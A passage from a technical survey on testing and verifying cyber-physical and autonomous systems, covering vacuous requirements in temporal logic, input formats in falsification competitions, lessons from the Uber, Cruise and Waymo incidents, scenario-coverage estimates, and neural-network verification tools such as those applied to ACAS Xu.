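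Beer and colleagues define a part of a formula as playing no role if the formula stays true whatever replaces that part. With Kupferman and Vardi's method, we need to check only the most demanding replacement for each occurrence. For example, in "every request is followed by a grant", we replace "grant" with something impossible. If the system still passes, it never receives a request.

Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, extended vacuity detection to recorded signals. They couldn't simply apply the same definition to single runs. A run satisfies "A or B" by satisfying either part, so the other part is replaceable, and every passing run of such a formula would count as vacuous. Their check therefore looks only at the condition. For AFC27, it tests whether a run satisfies

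$$G_{[11,50]}\,\neg(\text{rise} \lor \text{fall}).$$

If it does, the pass is vacuous. The time window matters because a sharp change after 5 or 10 seconds comes too early to affect the verdict. The check uses signals the campaign has already recorded, so it needs no new simulations.

Dokhanchi and colleagues applied the check to runs of the automatic transmission from an ordinary falsification tool.

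| Requirement | Runs that never met the condition |
|---|---|
| After a change from second gear to first, no return to second within 2.5 s | 1,989 of 2,000 |
| After a change into first gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 s | 1,994 of 2,000 |
| If the engine stays below 4,500 rpm, speed stays below 85 for 10 s | 97 of 307 |
| Speed exceeds 80 within 10 s, and the engine then stays below 4,500 rpm | 1,996 of 2,000 |

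Only six of the 2,000 simulations tested the rule about staying in first gear. Under Ball and Kupferman's definition, those six can be enough to make the whole test suite non-vacuous, so a count is more informative than a yes-or-no vacuity check.

If no run meets the requirement's condition, Ball and Kupferman call this weak vacuity when a different test could make the system meet it, and strong vacuity when no input could. More tests can fix weak vacuity. Strong vacuity means that the system can't do something the author of the requirement expected, so either the system or the requirement needs review.

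### Searching for the condition first

Vacuity-aware falsification splits the search into two stages. In the version by Dokhanchi's group, as Ferrère and colleagues describe it, the program first looks for an opening stretch of input that makes the condition true, then varies the rest of the input to violate the consequence. Another method fits a Gaussian process to estimate which inputs are likely to meet the condition. Prabhu and Savaliya (2022) use the system's step response (how its output reacts to a sudden change of input) to shorten the time interval that the optimizer has to explore.

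For AFC27, the tester can meet the condition without a search because the throttle is an input. Setting one segment to 5 degrees and the next to 50 is enough. A condition about gears is harder to meet because the controller sets the gear.

Khandait and colleagues don't report how often the competition's runs met the condition of AFC27, but the rate for random sampling can be roughly estimated. If each throttle setting is uniform between 0 and 61.2 degrees, 14 per cent of settings are below 8.8 and 35 per cent are above 40. About 47 per cent of random inputs would then contain a sharp change after the first 11 seconds. So roughly 7,000 of the 15,000 random runs tested the requirement.

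None of them violated it, yet ForeSee and GLLMPro each found a violation in all ten attempts, after fewer than three simulations on average. Even a high trigger count therefore can't show that the system meets the requirement, though a low one can show that a clean result barely tested it. A team could report the count along with the lowest robustness among the runs that met the condition.

### How often people write the wrong formula

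In one study that Dokhanchi and colleagues analysed, thirty people used a graphical tool to turn ten driving requirements from English into temporal logic. Twenty were from a university and had little or no experience with requirements, and the other ten were from industry and had worked with them. An automatic check of 87 of the resulting formulas found logical faults in 19, or 22 per cent. Five were always true or impossible to satisfy, nine had a redundant part, and five had a part that could not affect the verdict.

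The check doesn't compare a formula with the English sentence, so it would miss a consistent formula with the wrong speed limit. The share of wrong formulas may therefore be higher than 22 per cent. On the other hand, a redundant part can be harmless, and most participants were beginners.

Experience doesn't prevent such mistakes. In a separate online survey, Dokhanchi and colleagues asked for a formula meaning that at some time in the first 30 seconds the speed goes over 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. A participant with a background in formal logic answered

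$$F_{[0,30]}\big((\text{speed} > 100) \rightarrow G_{[0,20]}(\text{speed} > 100)\big),$$

where $F$ stands for "eventually". This formula is always true. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the "if–then" part is true at that moment. If the speed is above 100 throughout, the "if–then" part is true at the start. The participant should have used "and" instead of "if–then".

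The transmission experiment seems to contain the same mistake. In English, its last requirement is that the speed exceeds 80 within 10 seconds and the engine then stays below 4,500 revolutions per minute. The formula again has an "if–then" inside an "eventually", so any car that starts from rest satisfies it at time zero. In 1,996 runs, the car never reached 80 in the first 10 seconds, so those runs violate the English requirement but satisfy the formula.

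Falsification exposes formulas that are too strict more readily than formulas that are too lenient. If a formula is too strict, the search produces counterexamples that look harmless, and an engineer will probably correct the formula. The search finds no counterexamples when the formula is too lenient, so nobody has a reason to check it. After several campaigns, most of the remaining specification errors are therefore likely to be formulas that are too lenient.

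Automatic translation could reduce errors. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) translates English into linear temporal logic, a relative of STL without clock times or numerical signals. It uses small language models and picks each term from a list of the actions and objects that the robot's software defines. Its formula was logically equivalent to the correct one in 95.5 per cent of cases, about 1.4 times the rate of the best earlier method.

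Methods that skip this matching step tend to produce well-formed but wrong formulas. For example, they might turn "find the bookbag and then deliver it to shipping" into "eventually $p_1$, and then eventually $p_2$", without linking $p_1$ and $p_2$ to anything the robot can do.

Translations produced with 95.5 per cent accuracy still need checking. The fuel-cell model of Ferrère and colleagues has 23 requirements, and if translation errors were independent, all 23 would be translated correctly only about 35 per cent of the time. STL formulas also contain thresholds and time windows, which a translator can get wrong too.

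### What a correct formula leaves out

A formula can exactly match the English sentence it formalises and still miss dangerous behaviour. In AFC27, a throttle jump from 8.7 to 40.1 degrees counts as a sharp rise, but a larger jump from 9 to 61 doesn't, because it starts above 8.8. Ball and Kupferman note that designers often write the specification themselves, so they have probably overlooked any behaviour missing from it. This is a good reason to have someone else review the specification.

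In specification mutation testing, an engineer looks for such gaps by breaking the system on purpose. If the broken system still satisfies every requirement, the specification doesn't cover the part they changed. Engineers can also plant faults to measure how well a search finds violations, but here the engineer already has an input that makes the broken system misbehave, and only checks whether the misbehavior violates any formula.

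Suppose an engineer changes the fuel controller so that it injects 5 per cent too much fuel once the throttle has been still for six seconds. AFC27 covers only the period from one to five seconds after a sharp change, so the broken controller can still satisfy it. The competition's requirement AFC29 has no such condition. It limits the error to 0.7 per cent at every moment from 11 to 50 seconds, so a run with this fault would violate it.

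A requirement can also cover the right behaviour but set too loose a threshold. For the magnet controlled by a neural network, the competition uses two versions of one requirement that differ only in the position error allowed. In the fixed input format, random sampling and ARIsTEO each found violations in ten of ten runs with the stricter limit of 0.03. With 0.04, random sampling found them in four runs and ARIsTEO in one. Both limits are useful for comparing tools, but neither establishes how much position error a real machine can tolerate.

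Some requirements depend on an assumption that can fail in use, such as a working sensor. *Being correct is not enough* (2021) describes a case in which both the assumption and the guaranteed behaviour failed. An ordinary "if–then" formula is true in that case and gives no information about the guarantee. The paper instead uses a robust version of temporal logic, with truth values from 0000 for false to 1111 for true, and the result was 0011, which shows that the system met the guarantee only partly.

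Perception is especially hard to specify. An engineer can write "if a pedestrian is within 30 metres, the detector reports one within half a second", but no known formula over pixel values defines a pedestrian. In simulation, the monitor can take the pedestrian's position from the simulator. In a road test, people or another detector have to supply the labels, which can be wrong. Engineers can instead specify the result of the driving, as in the track experiment where the car had to stay at least 2.5 metres from a pedestrian. That requirement is easy to measure, but a car can satisfy it without detecting the pedestrian if its route happens to stay clear.

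### Learning from runs that pass

An unsuccessful campaign can still improve the specification if engineers inspect the runs that passed. The vacuous runs show which conditions the inputs fail to meet. The runs with the lowest output robustness show behavior that the formula only just allows and that an engineer may decide to forbid. For instance, a car might change gear nine times in ten seconds without violating any requirement. The team can then write a new requirement and check it against the recorded signals without running the simulator again. The new requirement still needs its own campaign, because the original one didn't search for violations of it.

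Passing runs also help to set thresholds. Specification mining looks for the tightest parameters that the observed runs satisfy. If the largest fuel error in the runs that met AFC27's condition was 0.002, the limit of 0.008 is four times that. The engineers might lower the limit so that a later controller change that doubled the error would violate it. They would first have to decide that the present behaviour is good enough, because mining a faulty system produces a requirement that permits its faults.

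Reviewers can't inspect every run, but they can examine a random sample and apply the rule of three if they find nothing objectionable. The resulting limit covers only faults they would recognise in the recorded signals.

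## Failures in service and scenarios outside the chosen parameters

A search checks even a well-written requirement only on the inputs it can generate. An example is requirement AT51 in the 2026 competition, under which a car that changes into first gear must stay in it for 2.5 seconds. Khandait and colleagues list results for Part-X, the tool that estimates the size of the failure region, in both of the competition's input formats. The transmission model and the requirement were the same in both.

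| Part-X on AT51 | Free format, smooth curves | Fixed format, constant steps |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that found a violation | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Average simulations needed | none found | 13.3 |
| 95% bounds on the failure region | 0 to 0 | 22% to 59% |

The rule for joining the control points changed between the two formats. In the free format, the Part-X team drew a smooth curve through evenly spaced points. In the fixed format, throttle and brake jump to a new value every five seconds. To violate AT51, the transmission must enter first gear and leave it again within 2.5 seconds. A sudden switch from braking to acceleration can probably cause this, whereas a smooth curve spreads the same change over several seconds.

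The free format also permits jumps, so it allowed every violating input from the fixed format. ForeSee, which used constant steps in both, found a violation in all ten runs in each format. The Part-X bound of zero may be nearly right for the team's smooth curves, but it is wrong for the inputs that the rules allow. The upper figures are also doubtful, because random sampling in the fixed format needed 20.5 simulations on average, which suggests a failure region of about 5 per cent.

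Steps aren't always the better choice. On AT52, the same rule for second gear, random sampling needed an average of 74.1 simulations with steps but only 4.1 in the free format. A team that can run a second campaign may therefore learn more by changing the input format than by doubling the number of simulations.

### Known and unknown scenarios

The automotive standard ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing in the vehicle has broken but its design can't cope with a situation. The standard calls these design shortcomings functional insufficiencies. It sorts scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether the vehicle handles them safely.

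| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | developers have identified the scenario, and the vehicle copes | developers have identified the scenario, and the vehicle can cause harm in it |
| Unknown | nobody has identified the scenario, but the vehicle would cope | nobody has identified the scenario, and the vehicle would cause harm |

Developers try to shrink both unsafe classes. A falsification campaign can find unsuspected dangerous parameter values in scenarios that someone has already described, but it can't test a scenario that the parameters don't express. The smooth-curve campaign on AT51 would leave the violating step inputs unknown and unsafe, and its result would have been the same if those inputs hadn't existed.

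Whether a scenario is known or unknown depends on how much detail people use to describe it. Developers may know that pedestrians cross roads away from crossings without knowing that their software mishandles a pedestrian who is pushing a bicycle.

### Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a second-by-second account.

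The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour. The software labelled her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, with several switches in between. With each new label, it discarded her earlier positions. It therefore treated a person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects that stood still or moved along the next lane.

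The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. To limit reactions to false alarms, engineers had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second, and then to brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. The operator was looking down towards her phone, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

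Uber knew that people jaywalked. Its operators routinely encountered jaywalkers and had practised with motorised dummies on a closed course, but those exercises were for training the operators and aren't evidence that the software had passed such a test. The NTSB's findings concern the design and its supervision, so the crash isn't a documented case of a falsification campaign that found no failures and was later proved wrong.

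The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and none of the company's 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode involved a test car hitting a pedestrian. But those trips tested the software and a human operator together. If attentive operators brake for every jaywalker, the cars won't hit any, however badly the software handles them.

The design did not account for enough of the ways pedestrians behave, so conclusions about the situations it anticipated did not hold for those on the road. A simulated campaign might have missed the problem even if it had included jaywalkers. After the crash, Volvo simulated how its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off in autonomous mode, would have responded. In 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and crossing angle, the braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the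 other three.

Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors. Suppose Uber had run a campaign with the same two parameters and a simulator that always labelled the woman correctly. Uber's software could predict a midblock crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed if it classified her consistently, so the campaign could well have found no failures. To expose the fault, the tester would also have had to vary the labels or simulate the raw sensor data.

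### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) gave a California regulator the results of an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

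Exponent traced the dragging to an error about where the impact had occurred. Just before the collision, the car's laser sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a mislabelled lane edge in its map kept the software from accepting that position. The car finally stopped because the trapped pedestrian made its wheels turn unevenly.

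Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) cites this as a reason to look for functional insufficiencies as well as defects. A requirement such as "after a side collision, the car pulls over" would not have exposed the problem if the monitor relied on the car's own record of the impact, because the car did pull over. The monitor would need the pedestrian's true position, and the requirement would have to forbid movement while anyone might be under the car.

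Neither investigation covered Cruise's wider safety processes, so their findings don't show whether the company had tested a similar scenario. Some staff used the terms "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" when discussing tracking a pedestrian in such an incident. If testers share that view, they will leave the scenario out of the parameter space.

A simpler scenario might have revealed part of the weakness. The car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while the pedestrian crossed its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She then stopped in the next lane, blocked by oncoming traffic. Koopman points out that she might have noticed the other car and run back. A tester could describe that scenario with two parameters, the moment she turns and her running speed, without imagining the collision that happened.

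Koopman and Exponent differ on whether the Cruise car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Exponent says in its summary that the collision may not have been avoidable even if the software had reacted to the first impact. Koopman cites a calculation in the body of the same analysis, according to which the car would have avoided contact if it had braked as soon as she entered the lane. She was then about 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead of the car, which was moving at 18.4 miles per hour. At an illustrative braking rate of 8 metres per second squared, the car would have needed 4.2 metres to stop, leaving less than 0.3 seconds for detection and brake delay. A fast computer could therefore have avoided the collision, but a human driver probably could not have.

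The accident revealed a previously unknown scenario. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, records that Cruise recalled software on 950 vehicles because it could make a car pull over after a collision when it should stay still. The recall mentions a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Engineers can now vary that person's position and posture in simulation, but they learned of the scenario from an injury rather than from a search.

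### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, which operates the largest driverless fleet in the United States, has issued several recalls after failures in both unusual and ordinary situations. In December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and Waymo's software mispredicted the pickup's path. Cars with the same software tend to fail in the same situation, as these two did, so their miles aren't fully independent tests.

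Two later recalls concerned stationary objects. One followed a May 2024 collision with a utility pole in a Phoenix alley, and the other, in 2025, concerned chains, gates and similar barriers. Test designers know that such objects exist, but they may lack a parameter for how thin a barrier is or for whether the map marks the edge of the road beside a pole.

The school-bus recall of December 2025 is harder to attribute to a missing type of scenario, because American drivers learn to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign. In Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped for such a bus and then drove around it. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 illegal passes in one school year, some of them after Waymo updated the software. The NTSB opened an investigation into the Austin cases in January 2026.

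Recall notices describe a defect and its remedy, but don't establish which tests the company had passed beforehand. If Waymo had tested stopped buses, the weak step was generalizing from those tests to other bus positions, traffic patterns and waiting times. A test that ended once the car had stopped would also have missed the Atlanta violation, just as AT1 misses a car that exceeds its speed limit right after 20 seconds. The violations after the update are a reason to search again around a repaired failure, with wider parameter ranges than the original incident suggests.

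A collision alone doesn't prove that the software performed badly. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had run into the road from behind a parked vehicle near a school. According to Waymo, the car braked from 17 to under 6 miles per hour before contact, and the child had minor injuries. The collision would violate a requirement of "no collision", but it might not violate one that compared the car with an attentive driver, although a reviewer could still ask whether 17 miles per hour was too fast near a school.

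### Estimating which scenario types are missing

Testers can use driving data to estimate whether their list of scenarios is complete. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) treat this as a coupon-collector problem, in which a collector receives random coupons and wants at least one of each type. Each type of coupon corresponds to a type of scenario in the driving data, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing.

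With $k$ equally common types, the expected number of observations needed to see them all is

$$k\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1k\right),$$

or about 519 for 100 types. Real scenario types are far from equally common, and the rarest ones determine how long the collection takes. If one of the 100 makes up only one observation in 100,000, the expected wait for that type alone is 100,000 observations.

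A tester who doesn't know the number of types can set a minimum frequency $p$ instead. At most $1/p$ types can be that common, so after $n$ independent observations the probability that any of them is still missing is at most

$$\frac{(1-p)^n}{p}.$$

After about 122,000 observations, the probability that at least one type with a frequency of $p = 1/10{,}000$ or higher remains unseen is below 5 per cent. This result does not cover rarer types. Each may be negligible by itself, but a thousand types with a frequency of one in 100,000 would together make up 1 per cent of all observations.

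The classification also has to be fine enough to distinguish combinations of events. Until the first impact, a log of the San Francisco accident might have contained only a pedestrian crossing and a car in the next lane. Both are common, and the danger came from their combination. A list of 200 types has 19,900 possible pairs, even without counting differences in order or timing.

Companies use a less formal version of this reasoning. In their interviews at nine companies, Song and colleagues heard of a "data saturation" criterion, under which a release depends on having enough driving data and on behaviour staying consistent as the miles accumulate. Participants also described adding road data and generated scenarios to their collections.

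Saturation does not rule out new scenario types. By the rule of three, if 10,000 hours of representative driving bring no new type, new types could still appear at a rate of up to 3 per 10,000 hours. At that upper rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would meet about three a day.

### Whether rare surprises add up

Koopman's *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) argues that surprises on the road may have a heavy tail, meaning that very many kinds of event are each extremely rare but together common enough to matter. A developer who fixes each failure after seeing it could then work for years without making the vehicle much safer.

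In a hypothetical example, two fleets each start with one dangerous surprise per 1,000 hours, and engineers permanently fix each kind of surprise the first time it occurs.

| | Few kinds | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 10 | 100,000 |
| Frequency of each kind | once in 10,000 hours | once in 100 million hours |
| Kinds fixed after 100,000 hours | almost certainly all 10 | about 100 |
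| Expected remaining rate | once in 22 million hours | once in 1,001 hours |

In the heavy-tail fleet, the engineers have fixed a hundred real problems and reduced the danger by about 0.1 per cent. If they replayed those hundred failures in simulation, the system would pass every test because the fixes work, but the rate of unexpected failures on the road would be almost unchanged.

Developers can check which fleet theirs resembles by counting how many kinds of surprise have occurred only once. In the heavy-tail fleet, nearly all of the hundred or so kinds seen would have occurred once. The Good–Turing estimate is then about 100 new kinds per 100,000 hours, or one per 1,000 hours, which matches the true rate. In the other fleet, each kind would have occurred about ten times, including occurrences that the repaired software handled without failing.

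The argument is weaker if one general response handles many kinds of surprise. A car that brakes for any solid object doesn't need a separate fix for sofas, ladders and fallen branches. The Cruise car had such a response. After it had stopped tracking the pedestrian reliably, it still braked for the occupied space in front of it, although too late. A heavy tail of situations therefore need not produce a heavy tail of failures, and only driving records can show how many of those situations the general responses handle.

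### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Those records are the best evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Koopman's argument. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a study by Waymo researchers, compares the company's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with human crash rates in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 92 per cent fewer with injured pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections.

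Insurance data support the same conclusion. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, counted liability claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's vehicles. They found two bodily injury claims, while human drivers would have produced about 26 over the same distance. Liability claims measure legal responsibility, so they leave out many crashes that another driver caused.

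Unlike scenario lists, service records include situations nobody thought of, at the rate they occur. If such situations had been injuring people at a high rate on those roads, the totals would include those injuries. The heavy tail may still exist, but during those miles it didn't cancel out Waymo's advantage in ordinary traffic.

The evidence is much weaker for deaths. At the average American rate, 56.7 million miles would produce about 0.6 deaths, so a record with no deaths would be unsurprising. The distance is only about a fifth of what Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires. The comparison also covers particular cities, roads and software versions, so expanding to motorways or snowy cities brings in situations that weren't part of the earlier driving.

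A low crash rate can also coexist with a systematic fault. If a car illegally passed school buses 19 times without hitting anyone, neither the crash count nor the injury rate would rise. To find such faults before a child is hit, operators have to monitor violations and near misses as well as crashes, and turn each new kind of event into a test scenario with parameter ranges wide enough to include similar cases.

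## Formal proof on the same systems: what it adds and what it shares with testing

Service records include situations that nobody parameterized, but they leave most of the possible inputs within any one scenario untried. Formal verification can cover all of those inputs at once because it computes with sets of states instead of single runs.

### Enclosing every run

The usual way to verify a neural controller in its closed loop is reachability analysis. The tool starts with the set of all permitted starting states. For each control step, it computes a set containing every command the network could give in those states, then a set containing every state the machine could pass through before the next command. If none of these sets of machine states overlaps the unsafe states before the time limit, no permitted starting state leads to a violation within that limit.

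The exact sets are usually too complicated to compute, so the tool uses simpler, larger sets called enclosures. An enclosure may include states that the machine never reaches. If it overlaps the unsafe states, the tool has neither proved the requirement nor found a violation.

A small example shows how quickly an enclosure can become useless. Suppose that a state $x$ starts between −1 and 1, the controller gives the command $-x/2$, and the next state is the sum of the two. The next state is then $x/2$, so the system settles towards zero. A tool that stores only ranges has −1 to 1 for the state and −0.5 to 0.5 for the command. It adds these as if both could be at their highest together, which gives a next range of −1.5 to 1.5. After $k$ steps the true range is $\pm 0.5^k$ and the enclosure is $\pm 1.5^k$. After ten steps every run is within 0.001 of zero, but the enclosure extends to 57.7.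 If states beyond 10 are unsafe, the proof fails at the sixth step.

Better tools track how the command depends on the state. They can also split the starting set into pieces. With 100 pieces, the enclosures in this example stay within 0.58 of zero after ten steps. But in more dimensions, the number of pieces grows as fast as the number of cells in a test grid.

### ACAS Xu: from single networks to whole encounters

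ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early version stored its advice in a large table, which researchers compressed by a factor of 1,000 into 45 neural networks with 300 neurons each. Once a second, one of these networks receives the distance to another aircraft, the speeds of both aircraft and two angles. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn.

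The first proofs covered only the networks. One property to prove was that the network advises a turn if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on a contest that included 186 such problems. Three tools settled all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 violations, under a time limit of less than two minutes per problem. In the original work, some of these problems took days, and attempts at others never finished.

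Even a complete set of such proofs doesn't establish that the aircraft stay apart, because that depends on how each turn changes the encounter and on what the networks advise a second later. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore analysed the closed loop. They assumed perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favour the system. They counted a violation when the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

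They made the number of cases finite by rounding the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings before the networks received them. They divided the possible near-collisions into 1,267,200 cells and worked backwards from each, one second at a time. At every step, they computed which earlier states could have led there and ran the networks to check whether they would have given the necessary advice. If a chain reached back beyond 60,760 feet, where the system becomes active, it described a complete encounter that ends in a near-collision.

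Bak and Tran set out to prove the system safe, but their program usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute. The near-collisions also occurred when they replayed the encounters with the original networks and no rounding. In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving away from the other aircraft's path, and the system turned it back into danger.

An earlier team had simulated 1.5 million encounters with these networks, using realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise, and estimated the probability of a near-collision at about $10^{-4}$. Near-collisions did occur in those simulations, but the team couldn't separate the effect of noise from faults in the advice. Bak and Tran repeated the campaign without noise, choosing random starts from the whole operating range. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations for each of two kinds of encounter. Batches averaged 17.07 near-collisions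 when both aircraft were at the same altitude, and 0.07 when the aircraft started at different altitudes and were converging.

At that average, a batch has about a 93 per cent chance of containing no near-collision, so a team that ran 1.5 million random simulations of converging aircraft would probably have found none, even though the system was unsafe. The rule of three would still have given a correct upper limit of two near-collisions per million encounters, because the actual rate was about one in 21 million. The comparison doesn't cover guided falsification, which might have found these cases sooner by searching for small separations.

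The proof succeeded only for fast aircraft. When the aircraft carrying the system flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the system with rounded inputs was safe in all 3.7 million cases, which took 32 minutes to check. At 964 feet per second, Bak and Tran found a near-collision with the original networks. Even at the higher speeds, the proof doesn't apply to the original networks, since they can give different advice when their inputs aren't rounded. Engineers would have to build the rounding into the aircraft to rely on the proof.

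### How far the tools reach

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the state of closed-loop proof. Four tools attempted 12 problems, all with controllers of at most a thousand neurons. A dash in the report's table means the tool has no listed result.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car behind a braking car | proved | proved | proved | proved |
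| Quadrotor reaching its altitude | proved | proved | – | unknown |
| Double pendulum, first controller | unknown | proved | – | proved |
| Single pendulum | proved | proved | violated | proved |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | – | unknown |

Other tools proved the same requirements for the quadrotor and the double pendulum, which confirms that "unknown" can simply mean a loose enclosure. On the quadrotor, CORA took 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only with starting ranges a hundred times narrower.

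The docking requirement limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target. JuliaReach proved it for half the range of starting velocities, but nobody has proved it for the full range, where simulation is still the only evidence. Simulations look stable, but CORA's enclosure "explodes over time", which Sasaki and colleagues attribute to the nonlinear speed limit. The narrow margin probably contributes too. At the closest and fastest permitted start, the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so an enclosure only 2 per cent too large would cross the limit.

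Verification tools can handle much larger networks when the network isn't controlling a machine. In the contest that Ladner and colleagues describe, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 per cent of the 3,373 problems in the main track. They included 18 on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, where the tool proved that certain small changes to the pixels don't change the answer. A closed loop is harder to verify because the enclosure from one step becomes the input to the next, so errors accumulate.

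### False proofs and bugs in verified software

A reported proof, unlike a counterexample, usually comes without a simple way to check it. In the 2023 contest, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set of image classifiers, but these results later turned out to be unreliable because of an issue with an external solver.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, created problems for which any proof of correctness must be wrong. They trained small networks to classify inputs correctly throughout a box, except at a planted point where the answer had to be wrong by a small margin. They kept a planted counterexample only if strong searches, including one with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, found no counterexample in its box. Of 260 planted counterexamples, 206 passed this filter, so in 206 cases a violation existed that thorough searches had missed.

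Three verifiers reported proofs for some of these problems. Marabou's 2023 version reported them for 29 of the 30 counterexamples in three networks, and its developers suspect the external solver again. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported false proofs on the same two networks because they shared a software library. A pooling layer averages neighbouring values within a window that moves across the image in steps. The library always treated the steps as being as wide as the window, and when they were not, it computed wrong bounds without a warning. The developers have since corrected the error, but it shows that agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence if they share code.

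The 2026 contest included 60 problems of this kind, some with planted counterexamples and some without. Five tools each reported 14 proofs, but the number of violations they found varied widely. α,β-CROWN found 45, Vibecheck 39, PyRAT 7 and CORA none. The organizers penalized α,β-CROWN once and NeuralSAT eight times, but they also penalize missing or invalid counterexamples, so these penalties weren't necessarily for false proofs.

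Another entry, SobolBox, treated a search that found no violation as grounds for reporting that a property holds. On the ACAS Xu problems, it gave this answer 115 times and was right every time. It found 42 of the 47 violations and left the other five undecided. A careful search that found nothing was thus very reliable for these small networks, which have five inputs and no planted traps, although SobolBox's developer acknowledges that such a result isn't a proof. On networks that generate images, SobolBox received two penalties.

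Testing also finds bugs in software that people have proved correct. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested three verified distributed systems in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They found 16 bugs, mostly where verified code meets unverified code, and some crashed servers or returned wrong results. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered.

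Random testing of C compilers gave a similar result. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs across the compilers tested. In CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, about six processor-years of testing found errors only in parts the proof did not cover.

Independent checking can reduce the risk of false proofs. Ladner and colleagues describe proofs that a separate program can check as a long-term goal for verifiers. Writing a second verifier is also becoming easier. Vibecheck, which was built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, came second in the 2026 contest without a penalty.

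### Proof and testing on the four inferences

A completed proof removes one of the four gaps between a clean result and a claim of safety.

| Inference | Clean falsification | Completed proof |
|---|---|---|
| From tested inputs to the whole parameter space | open | closed, if the verifier is correct |
| From the parameter space to situations in use | open | open |
| From the model to the machine | open, but the search can use a detailed simulator or the machine itself | open, and the model often has to be simpler |
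| From the formula to what people mean by "safe" | open | open |

Proofs can cover few situations. All four tools proved that the car in the table keeps a safe distance, but only for five seconds after the car ahead starts to brake in a particular way, and only for starting speeds between 30 and 30.2. Bak and Tran took about a minute to prove their rounded version of ACAS Xu safe with the speeds of the two aircraft fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second. That proof does not contradict the near-collisions at other speeds.

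A proof can also depend on assumptions about people. Another of the 12 problems concerns a system that advises pilots to climb or descend. For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA proved the requirement assuming that the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations. If the pilot always chooses the worst one, the aircraft come too close.

The single pendulum shows that a verdict can depend on how a tool models the system. Three tools modelled the controller as updating its command every 0.05 seconds and proved the requirement. The fourth, immrax, modelled it as acting continuously and found a violation. Each result may be correct for its own model, so engineers have to know which model matches their hardware. Ladner and colleagues also note that many verifiers implicitly assume exact real numbers, whereas computers round, so a counterexample very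 close to the limit can appear or disappear depending on the software that runs the network.

Engineers can allow for the model's error in a proof, as they can in a test. If two real aircraft can be up to 100 feet closer than they are in the model, engineers who need 500 feet of separation can prove that the model keeps them at least 600 feet apart. The proof then covers the real aircraft for every input in the set, provided that the error limit holds for all of them, whereas a test with the same margin covers only one input.

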